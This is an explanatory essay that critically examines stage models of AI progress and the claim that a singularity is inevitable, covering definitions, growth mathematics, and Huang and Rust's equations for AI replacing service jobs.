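# Stage Models of AI Progress and the Claim That a Singularity Is Only a Matter of Time

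## Stage models of AI and what "linear" means in them

A stage model of artificial intelligence describes progress as a sequence of named levels that AI reaches one after another. The best-known sequence goes from narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches people across most cognitive tasks, and then to superintelligence, which greatly exceeds people in nearly all cognitive domains. Many people who think in these terms expect superintelligence to bring a singularity, a point at which self-improving AI advances beyond what people can predict or control. Some also believe that a singularity is only a matter of time.

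Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has given different accounts of when the singularity arrives. In June 2025 he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". On 25 July 2026 he told the podcast Relentless, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). In a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said that "we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). He had moved the singularity from the present to the future in under five months, although AI had not become weaker in that time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists among the year's feats hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI generated in a single batch, and a 500,000-line program that engineers used AI to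 translate into another programming language in under two weeks.

The more likely explanation is that the word "singularity" has no fixed meaning. Sanders writes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026) that it has "no agreed measurable threshold and no set date", and the people who responded to Altman in July each applied a different test. Zahn, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), set the threshold at AI that can improve itself. Brian Jackson, a research director whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, wanted to see AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), used the definition of the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, which they read as requiring both superhuman intelligence and repeated self-improvement. They concluded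 that we are not in a singularity, partly because a language model's parameters stay frozen after training and people have to start the next training run.

Altman, by contrast, had already described researchers' use of AI to build better AI as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" in 2025. Two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether the last stage has begun if one defines self-improvement as happening inside one running model and the other also includes a laboratory's cycle of research and retraining.

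### Three stage models and their purposes

The sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence owes much to two books, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes the key passages. Kurzweil describes narrow AI as performing a specific function "at human levels or better", and expects it to become less narrow as engineers combine methods. Bostrom describes AI passing the human baseline, then the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and later reaching "strong superintelligence" far above that. A chess program ranks low in this sequence however well it plays, because a higher rank requires breadth.

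Bostrom and Kurzweil both used the stages in their books to argue about the future. Bostrom asked how quickly machines would overtake people. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts Kurzweil's predictions that an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029, and that the Singularity, in which people multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, will arrive by 2045.

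OpenAI's five levels had a more modest job. The company shared them with employees in July 2024 as a way to track its own progress, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* gives the list:

1. Chatbots, with conversational language.
2. Reasoners, with human-level problem-solving.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organization.

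OpenAI's leaders told staff that its systems stood at level 1 and were "on the cusp" of level 2. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, noted that neither AGI nor superintelligence appears on the list of levels, so nobody outside could tell which level would count as reaching either. This mattered because OpenAI's board then had the power to decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's license covered only technology that came before it. The levels also describe different kinds of ability, such as conversation, action and invention, which have no common unit, and the list doesn't show how far apart neighboring levels are.

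Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023, in *Position*) is the most carefully specified of the three. It grades how well a system does a task compared with people (performance) separately from how wide a range of tasks it does that well (generality). The performance percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so an AI's written English is compared only with that of fluent, literate people.

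| Level | Performance threshold | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
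| 5. Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A general system reaches a level by meeting its threshold on most cognitive tasks, and it may perform at a higher level on some of them. Chatbots in 2023 were already Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging overall. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks to include and what share a system must pass, though they expected the share to be very high and probably below 100%. The review *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the scheme's classification of systems as either "narrow" or "general" and propose five levels of generality instead. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the scheme offers a structured space in place of a single threshold but has no established procedure for revising its levels or choosing its benchmarks.

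Even within Google DeepMind, researchers define the top level differently. Morris and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that outperforms every individual human across a wide range of tasks. Three years later, Genewein and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the earlier paper, set a much higher bar. They require superintelligence to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

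Morris and colleagues wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, and they took the levels of driving automation as their precedent. The precedent is useful because engineers can agree on what a fully self-driving car would have to do without agreeing on when anyone will build one, or whether cars will pass through each lower level on the way. Morris and colleagues warned that the rate of progression between levels "may be nonlinear", and they treated the order in which AI acquires particular skills as an open question with consequences for safety. They also put autonomy on a separate scale, because people may choose to give a highly capable system little freedom to act.

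### The four assumptions that turn a classification into a forecast

To turn a list of stages into a prediction, a forecaster has to add assumptions. The single-scale assumption is that all minds and machines can be ranked from less to more intelligent on one line. Bostrom's account of a climb from the human baseline to strong superintelligence depends on it. Genewein and colleagues make it more precise by treating AGI and superintelligence as regions on one continuum. Their scale is the Legg–Hutter score, an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. They use the score as a theoretical guide, not to measure any system, and they accept that real systems' abilities may be uneven compared with people's. Riemer and Peter reject the assumption outright because, in their view, humans and machines do not progress along a single shared scale.

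The fixed-order assumption is that AI reaches the stages in one predictable sequence. In his 2025 essay, Altman describes one new stage a year, with agents that do real cognitive work arriving in 2025, systems that figure out novel insights "likely" arriving in 2026, and robots that do tasks in the real world, which "may" arrive in 2027. OpenAI's numbered levels suggest the same kind of sequence, though Goldman pointed out that the company might skip a level or two. By December 2026 Altman sounded less sure about the order. He said that the order in which the next models might invent things, from video games and chips to space elevators, would probably be "very unpredictable, but the trend seems certain at this point".

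The steady-pace assumption concerns that trend and has a strong and a weak version. The strong version holds that progress from stage to stage continues at a regular rate. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) relied on something close to this when it projected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years from the "amazingly steady curve" of improvement in computer hardware. The weak version holds only that progress never stalls for good. The writer Sam Harris stated it in a TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016), saying that the rate does not matter because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone" (transcript on Digitalcast).

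Taken literally, Harris's sentence is false. Suppose AI is at half of human level, and each year it closes half of the remaining distance to a ceiling at 90% of human level. It would improve every year forever without reaching human level. The weak version therefore also needs the premise that no ceiling lies below the stage in question. Growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a ceiling follows an S-curve, and during the steep part there may be no way to tell how high the ceiling is.

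The steady-uptake assumption is that once AI can do a kind of task, it takes over that work at a constant rate. Vinge expected automation to replace "higher and higher level jobs", leaving truly productive work to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". Ming-Hui Huang and Roland Rust have a similar model of service jobs, in which AI advances from mechanical to analytical, intuitive and finally empathetic tasks. Morris and colleagues deliberately left uptake out of their levels, because legal, social and practical obstacles can keep a capable system out of use. For example, they rated the image generator DALL-E 2 Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users found it too hard to write prompts that produced its best results.

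### Linear ranking and exponential growth

Critics often call stage models "linear", and defenders reply that AI progress is exponential, but these claims are about different things. Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain that "linear" in this debate describes the ranking of abilities, not the speed of development. A forecaster who draws an exponential curve plots intelligence against time. Unless intelligences can be ranked in a linear order, the vertical axis can't measure intelligence, and "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially". An intelligence explosion is therefore compatible with a linear model and in fact requires one.

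Anyone who says that intelligence is growing exponentially has to supply a unit and a reason to prefer that unit to its logarithm. If a test gives the best AI of five successive years scores of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the scores grow exponentially. Their base-2 logarithms are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which grow linearly. Both sets of scores rank the systems in the same order, so a ranking alone cannot show whether the growth is exponential or linear.

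Some quantities in AI do have natural units. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. They multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms, and round the product of 11.25 down to about tenfold a year. Effective compute has therefore been growing exponentially, but they leave open whether ability has too. With tenfold yearly growth in compute, ability would rise by one equal step a year if each step required ten times as much effective compute as the last, but would grow exponentially if it were proportional to compute.

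### Two senses of "singularity"

In the broad sense, a singularity is a point at which self-improving AI outruns human prediction or control. Vinge, who gave the classic account, called it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued that when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster and will include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He thought this change would be as large as the step from animals to humans. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster.

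Vinge named four routes to the singularity, not all of them through AI: superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human mind. He knew that the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in the 1950s, but thought that von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity. Altman's 2025 essay uses the same word for a change without a sudden break. In it, "the singularity happens bit by bit" along "one smooth curve", and people get used to each wonder in turn. On that account, it is hard to say what observation would distinguish the time just before the singularity from the time just after it.

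The mathematical sense is stricter. A finite-time singularity is a quantity that grows without limit before a definite date. Exponential growth never produces one. If a quantity x grows at a constant proportional rate k, so that dx/dt = kx, then x is finite on every date, however large it becomes. The outcome changes if the proportional rate itself rises with x. The simplest case is dx/dt = kx², which gives hyperbolic growth:

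x(t) = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t)

Here x₀ is the starting value, and x goes to infinity as t approaches 1/(kx₀). With x₀ = 1 and k = 0.1 per year, x reaches 2 after 5 years, 4 after 7.5 and 8 after 8.75. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and x has no finite value at year 10. An exponential with the same starting value and initial growth rate reaches about 2.7 at year 10.

Genewein and colleagues note that only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity, and that people now use the word for any very rapid AI takeoff. They also expect that friction in finite systems would slow growth long before the critical date and bend the curve into an S, though nobody knows where that would happen for automated AI research. Exponential growth with a high enough ceiling could outpace human prediction and control without any quantity becoming infinite. A quantity could also grow hyperbolically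 for some years and flatten before anything dramatic happened. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, criticizes an intermediate version, which doesn't require infinite growth but does require a unit of intelligence, since it holds that self-improving agents quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human".

### The inference in numbered steps

Harris's position, in the summary by NPR Illinois in *Sam Harris* (2017), is that superhuman AI is "not a question of if but when". Spelled out in full, and extended from superhuman AI to a singularity, the reasoning goes like this:

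1. All minds and machines have a place on one scale from less to more intelligent, and human level is a point on that scale (the single-scale assumption).
2. AI moves up the scale through known stages in a known order, from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence (the fixed-order assumption).
3. This movement continues, or at least never stalls for good, and no ceiling lies below the last stage (the steady-pace assumption).
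4. As AI becomes able to do a kind of work, it takes that work over, and the work of designing AI is no exception (the steady-uptake assumption).
5. AI that designs better AI, which then designs still better AI, improves so fast that people can no longer predict or control it.
6. A singularity will therefore come, and only its date is uncertain.

Step 5 goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who coined the phrase "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the argument more formally. For step 5 to describe a singularity in the mathematical sense, the proportional rate of improvement would also have to keep rising as AI improves.

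The conclusion depends more on steps 3 and 4 than on step 2. It could still hold if step 2 failed, for instance if AI became superhuman at AI research while remaining poor at much else. Steps 3 and 4 depend partly on what people decide to do, which Harris allowed for with the words "unless we are interrupted". Vinge did not think interruption was possible. He wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because each advance brings such a large competitive advantage that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first. Altman, in the same December podcast in which he said the singularity was close, called for common limits on how fast and how far recursive self-improvement may go, which makes sense only if people can still choose its pace.

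The passage of time cannot refute a prediction that has no deadline. Vinge did set one, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described what people would see if it were never coming. In that case, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work for each new generation of chips, and the world would end up with very powerful machines but no intellectual runaway.

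## A stage model in equations: Huang and Rust on AI and service jobs

Most stage models leave their assumptions unstated. In *Artificial Intelligence in Service* (2018), Huang and Rust state three assumptions, express them in differential equations and derive five propositions about which service jobs AI will take over first. The equations describe employment, but Huang and Rust connect the last stage with Kurzweil's singularity, so readers can check which assumptions lead to it.

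Ming-Hui Huang is a professor at National Taiwan University, and Roland Rust is a marketing professor at the University of Maryland. Huang traces the theory to a 2014 conference talk about Baby X, software that recognizes and simulates emotions. At a symposium the next year, people said frontline service workers were irreplaceable because their work involves emotion, but Huang thought this technology could replace them too.

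### Four intelligences and five stages

Huang and Rust distinguish four intelligences and argue that AI develops them in a predictable order. Each of the first four stages begins when AI starts to do tasks that need the next intelligence in that order.

| Stage | Start | What AI begins to do | Example of AI | Jobs that rely on the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t = 0 | Mechanical: routine, repeated tasks with little learning | McDonald's ordering kiosks | Call center agents, waiters, taxi drivers |
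| 2 | T₁ | Analytical: logical problem-solving and learning from data | Deep Blue, which plays chess | Accountants, financial analysts, engineers |
| 3 | T₂ | Intuitive: creative thinking and adjusting to new situations | AlphaGo, which plays Go | Marketing managers, lawyers, doctors |
| 4 | T₃ | Empathetic: recognizing emotions and responding to them | Replika, a companion chatbot | Psychiatrists, negotiators |
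| 5 | t → ∞ | All kinds of service, better than people | None | All |

Huang and Rust describe the dispute over whether a machine could have emotions, but they think that for service work it may be enough if empathetic AI "demonstrates" emotions, even if it doesn't feel them.

Most jobs use all four intelligences. A physician listens to heartbeats (mechanical), uses a decision support system (analytical), makes a diagnosis (intuitive) and tells a patient they have cancer (empathetic). Huang and Rust therefore argue that AI replaces people task by task. AI augments the worker while it can do only some of a job's tasks, and it can replace the worker completely once it can do all of them.

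Huang and Rust call an intelligence "higher" if AI takes longer to emulate it. By that definition alone, AI must master the higher intelligences later, and no observation could count against the order. The order can be tested only because they also describe each intelligence independently, for example as routine or creative. These two criteria sometimes rank the same task differently. In 2018 they listed waiters among the workers who need mostly mechanical skills, but *Engaged to a Robot?* (2020) gives waiting tables as an example of routine, simple work that mechanical AI cannot easily do, because the work requires context.

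### The three assumptions

Assumption 1 is that AI replaces workers in mechanical tasks first, then in analytical, intuitive and empathetic tasks. Huang and Rust support it partly with a rule of thumb from the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who said that AI can replace any task that takes less than a second of thought. A guard who watches security footage has a complex job, but much of it consists of one-second tasks that AI could take over. But Ng's rule does not imply this order, because most people can see in under a second that a face looks sad, and recognizing emotions is an empathetic task.

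Generative AI has made the order harder to defend. The *Brief for the Canada House of Commons Study* (2023) quotes a forecast that automation was unlikely to reach highly creative occupations for decades, and points out that exactly ten years later AI was writing, making images and developing software. Huang and Rust (2024), in *Automating Creativity*, agreed that creative jobs no longer seemed safe, but judged the generative AI of the time not very creative. They had never claimed the order was strict. In 2018 they wrote that each intelligence "mostly" precedes the next, and in a summary of that paper they wrote that the order holds "roughly".

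Assumption 2 is that job losses are proportional to the tasks that AI takes over. If AI can do half of all mechanical tasks, firms will need only about half as many people to provide the same service. Huang and Rust give the example of automated phone menus, which reduced the number of telephone service staff.

The words "the same service" matter because demand can grow. If AI halves the labor a service requires, and customers respond to lower prices by buying twice as much, employment does not change. Jobs can also absorb new tasks. Huang and Rust acknowledge in a footnote that a bank teller may become "more of an adviser and less of a clerk". Albrecht goes further in *You are not a horse*, arguing that "a job is more than a task list". In Albrecht's view, the money a firm saves by automating one task creates other tasks in the same job, such as reviewing work and managing clients. Assumption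 2 is more plausible where demand is fixed and the remaining tasks do not expand, as on a phone line that receives a set number of routine calls.

Assumption 3 is that AI replaces workers at a rate equal to a constant, k, times the number still working in that intelligence. Tawil, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that forecasts of job loss diverge because they depend on many separate factors, including how fast AI improves and spreads, how well it substitutes for labor, how firms and workers adapt, and what the models cost. Huang and Rust's k combines all of these in one number, which stays constant only if none of the factors change or their changes cancel out.

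### The equations and a worked example

Let M(t), A(t), I(t) and E(t) be the shares of the original mechanical, analytical, intuitive and empathetic jobs that people still hold at time t. Each share equals 1 until its stage begins. For mechanical jobs, Assumption 3 gives:

dM/dt = −kM(t)

The solution is:

M(t) = exp(−kt)

The other shares follow the same curve from a later start:

A(t) = exp(−k(t − T₁))

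I(t) = exp(−k(t − T₂))

E(t) = exp(−k(t − T₃))

The differential equations for these three appear to contain a misprint. The analytical one, for example, has −kA(t − T₁) on the right side, but Huang and Rust's solution satisfies dA/dt = −kA(t).

To illustrate, suppose k is 0.1 a year and the first four stages begin at years 0, 10, 20 and 30. Huang and Rust do not estimate any of these numbers. The last column assumes that the four groups of jobs started out the same size.

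| Year | Mechanical jobs left | Analytical jobs left | Intuitive jobs left | Empathetic jobs left | All jobs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 37% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| 20 | 14% | 37% | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| 30 | 5% | 14% | 37% | 100% | 39% |
| 40 | 2% | 5% | 14% | 37% | 14% |

The model is linear in the sense that each group loses workers at a rate proportional to the number left, so the group shrinks exponentially over time. AI replaces 9.5% of the original mechanical workers in the first year but only 3.5% in the eleventh, because fewer remain. Each group loses workers fastest when its stage begins.

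Total employment, by contrast, falls almost in a straight line for forty years, by 16 to 25 percentage points each decade, because a new group starts to lose jobs every ten years, just as losses in the older groups slow. After year 40 no new group starts to lose jobs, and the total falls by only about 9 points in the next decade. A steady fall in total employment would therefore not show that AI was replacing any particular kind of work at a steady pace.

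Huang and Rust also calculate how important each skill is for the jobs that people still have. They define the relative importance of mechanical skill as its remaining share divided by the sum of all four:

M\*(t) = M(t) / (M(t) + A(t) + I(t) + E(t))

In the example, each skill starts at 25%. By year 10, mechanical skill has fallen to 11% and the other three have risen to 30% each. Analytical skill then starts to lose importance too, falling to 15% by year 20, while intuitive and empathetic skill rise to 40% each. Empathetic skill reaches 64% at year 30. Huang and Rust conclude that business schools should be careful not to oversupply analytical skills, and should put more weight on intuition and empathy.

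But the number of empathetic jobs never grows in this model. Empathy becomes more important only because the other jobs disappear. Its share is 64% at year 30, when the total has shrunk to 39% of its original size. The model has no new empathetic jobs for an accountant who retrains for that kind of work.

The change in relative importance follows a simple rule. Let X be the remaining share of a skill that AI has begun to replace, S the sum of all four shares, and n the number of skills that AI has not yet begun to replace. Differentiating X/S gives:

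d(X/S)/dt = −nkX/S²

In Stage 4, n is zero and relative importance stops changing. Empathetic skill stays at 64%, and all four kinds of job disappear at the same proportional rate.

This result depends on using the same k for every intelligence. In an appendix, Huang and Rust allow four different rates and show that weaker versions of their second and third propositions still hold. They do not return to the fourth proposition, that empathetic skill remains the most important in Stage 4, and it can fail when the rates differ. If AI replaced empathetic workers at a rate of 0.3 a year in the example, a smaller share of empathetic workers than of intuitive workers would remain from year 35 on. By year 40, 5% of empathetic workers and 14% of intuitive workers would remain.

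### A constant rate compared with the Bass model

Huang and Rust write that their third assumption is similar to those of the Bass model, which describes how new products spread. Frank Bass published the model in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on data for eleven products. Its basic assumption is that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many people have already bought the product.

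*The Bass Model* gives the formula. If F(t) is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought, the rate at which the remaining ones buy is:

p + qF(t)

Here p measures innovation, or influence from outside the group of buyers, and q measures imitation of earlier buyers. Starting from no buyers, the solution is:

F(t) = (1 − exp(−(p + q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) exp(−(p + q)t))

If q is zero, F(t) becomes 1 − exp(−pt), which is Huang and Rust's replacement curve with p in place of k, so their model is the Bass model without imitation. Both curves slow toward the end because few people remain, but only imitation produces the slow start of an S-curve.

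*Product Adoption and Diffusion* reports average values of p between 0.0007 and 0.03, and average values of q between 0.38 and 0.53. The table compares uptake at a constant rate with uptake at two opposite corners of that range.

| Years since start | Constant rate, k = 0.1 | Bass, p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 | Bass, p = 0.0007 and q = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 39% | 33% | 2% |
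| 10 | 63% | 81% | 21% |
| 20 | 86% | Over 99% | 98% |

With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, uptake stays below the constant-rate curve for the first six years and then rises above it. A forecaster who saw the first year's uptake of just under 4% and assumed a constant rate would predict 31% after ten years, but the Bass model gives 81%. Slow early uptake is therefore weak evidence that uptake will stay slow.

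*Diffusion of New Products* describes the Bass pattern as recurring across many products, services and countries. Job replacement may not follow it, since a firm reorganizing its staff faces different obstacles from a household buying an appliance. But firms do learn from each other's experience, and Huang and Rust offer no evidence that imitation doesn't affect job replacement.

A slow start would also solve a problem with dating the stages. Huang and Rust define Stage 4 as starting when AI "begins to provide empathetic service", and their examples suggest that Replika was already doing so by 2018, yet they describe Stage 2 as just emerging. If jobs disappeared at a constant rate, empathetic jobs should have been disappearing at full speed as soon as Stage 4 began, whereas an S-curve allows many years to pass between the first product and large job losses.

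The Bass model assumes that uptake will eventually be complete, because it counts only customers "all of whom will eventually adopt the product". Replacing Huang and Rust's curve with an S-curve would therefore change the timing of job losses but not their endpoint.

### Where the singularity enters

Stages 1 to 4 all start at finite times, but Huang and Rust place Stage 5 at infinite time. They prove the fifth proposition by taking the limit of each exponential as t goes to infinity, which is zero. At any finite time, some human jobs remain. In the worked example, people still hold about 0.09% of the original empathetic jobs at year 100.

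Huang and Rust state the proposition differently in the main text, where AI either replaces all human jobs or "completely integrates with human workers", and in the appendix, where "no human jobs exist". The integration they describe ranges from dividing tasks between people and AI to brain implants and an "Internet of brains". The equations cannot represent any of these forms of integration because they only count the human jobs that remain.

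Huang and Rust discuss the singularity after the mathematics. They describe complete replacement as the worst case and identify it with Kurzweil's concern about "technology becoming completely dominant in all forms of intelligence over humans". They also cite Harris's view that AI will keep advancing unless something much worse happens to society first, and Vinge on the danger of connected machines. In their summary of the paper, they define the singularity as AI that is smarter than people at all four levels, and say we "may" face it. This definition is close to what other writers call superintelligence and doesn't require AI to improve itself.

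None of this follows from the equations, which have no variable for how capable AI is. Huang and Rust discuss AI that learns by itself and suggest that computers could evolve much faster than brains did, but k does not rise as AI improves. In the equations, job losses in Stage 4 also keep slowing down, whereas growth toward a finite-time singularity keeps speeding up.

Even the complete loss of human jobs is an assumption in mathematical form. It follows because every kind of work starts to decline at some finite time, k stays above zero forever, and nothing stops the decline before zero. Huang and Rust themselves mention something that could stop it. Some customers may pay extra for human service, just as some people still go to movie theaters although they could watch television. If such customers preserved a tenth of empathetic jobs, the equation would become:

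E(t) = 0.1 + 0.9 exp(−k(t − T₃))

The share of jobs left would then level off at 10%. After the first year of Stage 4, it would be 91.4%, compared with 90.5% in the original model, so early data would do little to show whether the last human jobs would disappear.

Huang and Rust call their model "simple and stylized", and most of their propositions are about which skills lose importance first. They say that later stages may take longer because higher intelligences are harder to build, and that this would not affect the propositions. They are right as long as every stage has a finite length. If AI never started on empathetic work, E(t) would remain at 1 and human jobs would not disappear.

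### Later versions, tests and criticism

In *Engaged to a Robot?*, Huang and Rust reduce the four intelligences to mechanical, thinking and feeling, with thinking now covering both analytical and intuitive intelligence. This makes the theory harder to refute, because it no longer matters much whether AI learned to analyze before it learned to create. Huang and Rust also describe AI development as cumulative: AI at a higher level typically has the lower abilities as well.

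The purpose of the model changed too. Huang and Rust now advise firms to use mechanical AI to standardize service, thinking AI to personalize it and feeling AI to build customer relationships. They allow the types to mix, and class many customer service chatbots as "mechanical feeling AI", which handles emotional but repetitive conversations. This classifies service tasks well but fits less well with a fixed sequence, since a simple form of feeling AI can be in wide use before thinking AI has matured. Huang recalls that the two had "somewhat modified our emphasis from replacement to collaboration" to make the theory easier to accept. Huang still regarded collaboration and replacement as linked, with AI augmenting workers until it can replace them fully.

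Huang, Rust and the finance professor Vojislav Maksimovic tested the theory in 2019 with US Department of Labor data. They sorted the tasks workers reported into physical, thinking and feeling tasks, and compared 2006 with 2016, according to the University of Maryland's *Analysis of U.S. Labor Data Suggests 'Reskilling' Workers for a 'Feeling Economy'* (2019). They found that work across the economy had shifted toward feeling tasks, and that pay for feeling tasks had grown faster than pay for thinking tasks. Rust gave the example of financial analysts, who now leave more of the analysis to software and spend more time reassuring clients.

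These results agree with the general direction of the theory, but the shift from thinking to feeling came earlier than the 2018 model implies. In Stage 1 of that model, analytical, intuitive and empathetic skills gain importance equally, and empathetic skills start to gain on analytical ones only in Stage 2. Huang and Rust wrote in 2018 that Stage 2 was just emerging, but the shift took place between 2006 and 2016. Either AI had begun to replace analytical work sooner than they thought, or something other than AI caused part of the shift. Comparing two years also cannot show whether k is constant.

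Vorobeva, El Fassi and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Skills Don't Protect Service Workers from Replacement by Artificial Intelligence*, tested how workers react to AI. In a survey of 419 service workers, those who relied more on thinking tasks were somewhat more afraid that AI would replace them (a correlation of 0.21). In an experiment, 585 service workers identified emotions from facial expressions. Among those who believed they were playing against an AI, people told that the game relied on feeling got 97.3% right, and people told that it relied on thinking got 88.2% right, although the task was the same. In another experiment, after a reminder about AI, the average fear score was 2.36 out of 9 for people who had written about thinking tasks and 2.93 for those who had written about feeling tasks. This is the reverse of what the researchers predicted, which makes the experiment harder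 to interpret. Despite the paper's title, none of its five studies measured whether AI had replaced anyone.

Rust has also cited later tech layoffs as evidence for the theory. In the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Tech Layoffs Signal Feeling Economy Shift* (2024), he says that he and Huang "predicted this exact phenomenon" when they forecast the decline of thinking jobs. But they had not estimated k or any of the starting dates, so layoffs in almost any year would have fitted the prediction. The job market outside tech was also strong at the time, and a broad decline in thinking jobs should have affected other industries too.

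A different criticism is that the theory underestimates AI's emotional abilities. The Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership (CISL), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Feeling Economy*, makes this point about the 2019 version and calls such research exploratory. Huang and Rust had already said in 2018 that AI would eventually do empathetic work, so the disagreement is mainly about when. They have since written an article on how companies can use generative AI for empathetic customer care, which Stone introduces in *Creating a Machine That Feels and Cares*. Huang (2026), in *Service Feeling and the Future of Both*, says the article divides such care into four stages of its own: recognizing an emotion, understanding it, managing the response and building a connection. Huang has most recently been studying AI that can "create and act", and now asks how people and AI can provide better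 care together.

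## Mathematical and philosophical arguments on when stages lead to a singularity

Huang and Rust's equations predict the end of human jobs only because every kind of work in them starts to decline at a finite date. That condition may not hold for real AI, so the claim that a singularity is only a matter of time raises two questions: whether AI is certain to reach the last stage eventually, and whether progress can speed up so much that some quantity becomes infinite on a definite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. The answers are independent. AI might be certain to reach superintelligence but get there slowly, or it might have only a 40% chance of ever reaching a stage from which growth would explode.

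### When AI is certain to reach the last stage

Suppose AI has one stage left to reach. The hazard, h(t), is the chance per year that AI reaches it at time t if it has not done so already. Let H(t) be the hazard added up over all the years to t. The probability that AI has still not arrived is:

S(t) = exp(−H(t))

This probability falls to zero only if H(t) grows without limit. If H(t) levels off, there is a nonzero chance that AI never arrives.

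If AI has a constant hazard of arriving of 5% a year, the cumulative hazard grows without limit. The chance that AI has not arrived is about 8% after 50 years and approaches zero over time. If the hazard instead starts at 10% a year and decays as 0.10 exp(−t/20), perhaps because researchers try their most promising ideas first, the cumulative hazard never exceeds 0.10 × 20 = 2. The chance that AI never arrives is then exp(−2), or about 13.5%.

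| Years waited | Not arrived, constant 5% hazard | Not arrived, decaying hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 46% |
| 20 | 37% | 28% |
| 50 | 8% | 16% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 14% |
| No limit | 0% | 13.5% |

At any point in the first 30 years, AI is more likely to have arrived under the decaying hazard than under the constant one, but only the constant hazard makes its eventual arrival certain. A high chance of early arrival is therefore weak evidence that AI is certain to arrive eventually.

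A hazard can also fall toward zero and still make arrival certain, if it falls slowly enough. With h(t) = 1/(t + 10), the hazard starts at 10% a year and drops to 1.7% by year 50, but its sum over time grows without limit. The chance that AI has not arrived is 10/(t + 10), which is 17% at year 50 and 1% at year 990. The average wait is infinite. The last stage would then be only a matter of time, but knowing that would not help anyone make plans.

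Harris's premise that any progress is enough does not establish the condition on the hazard. Under the decaying hazard, AI has some chance of moving up a stage in every future year but may never do so. Vinge's argument about competition is more useful, because rivalry between companies or countries could keep the hazard from decaying.

The probability of passing through several stages is the product of the probabilities of each transition, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. If AI has to make four transitions, and each eventually succeeds with probability 0.8 once the earlier ones have, all four succeed with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. For a 90% chance of reaching the final stage, each transition would need a probability of more than 97%. A forecaster who thinks that success at one stage makes the next easier should use higher figures for the later transitions, but any figure below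 1 leaves some chance that AI never reaches the final stage.

### Stages that get shorter

A singularity in the mathematical sense requires AI to pass through infinitely many steps of improvement in a finite time. Suppose the first step takes 8 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. All the steps together then take 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 16 years.

Now suppose step n takes 8/n years, so that the steps take 8, 4, 2.7, 2 years and so on. This history is identical to the previous one for the first 12 years. Progress still speeds up forever, and the thousandth step takes only three days, but the total time grows without limit. AI finishes the tenth step after 23 years, the hundredth after 41 and the thousandth after 60, and by any given date it has completed only finitely many steps.

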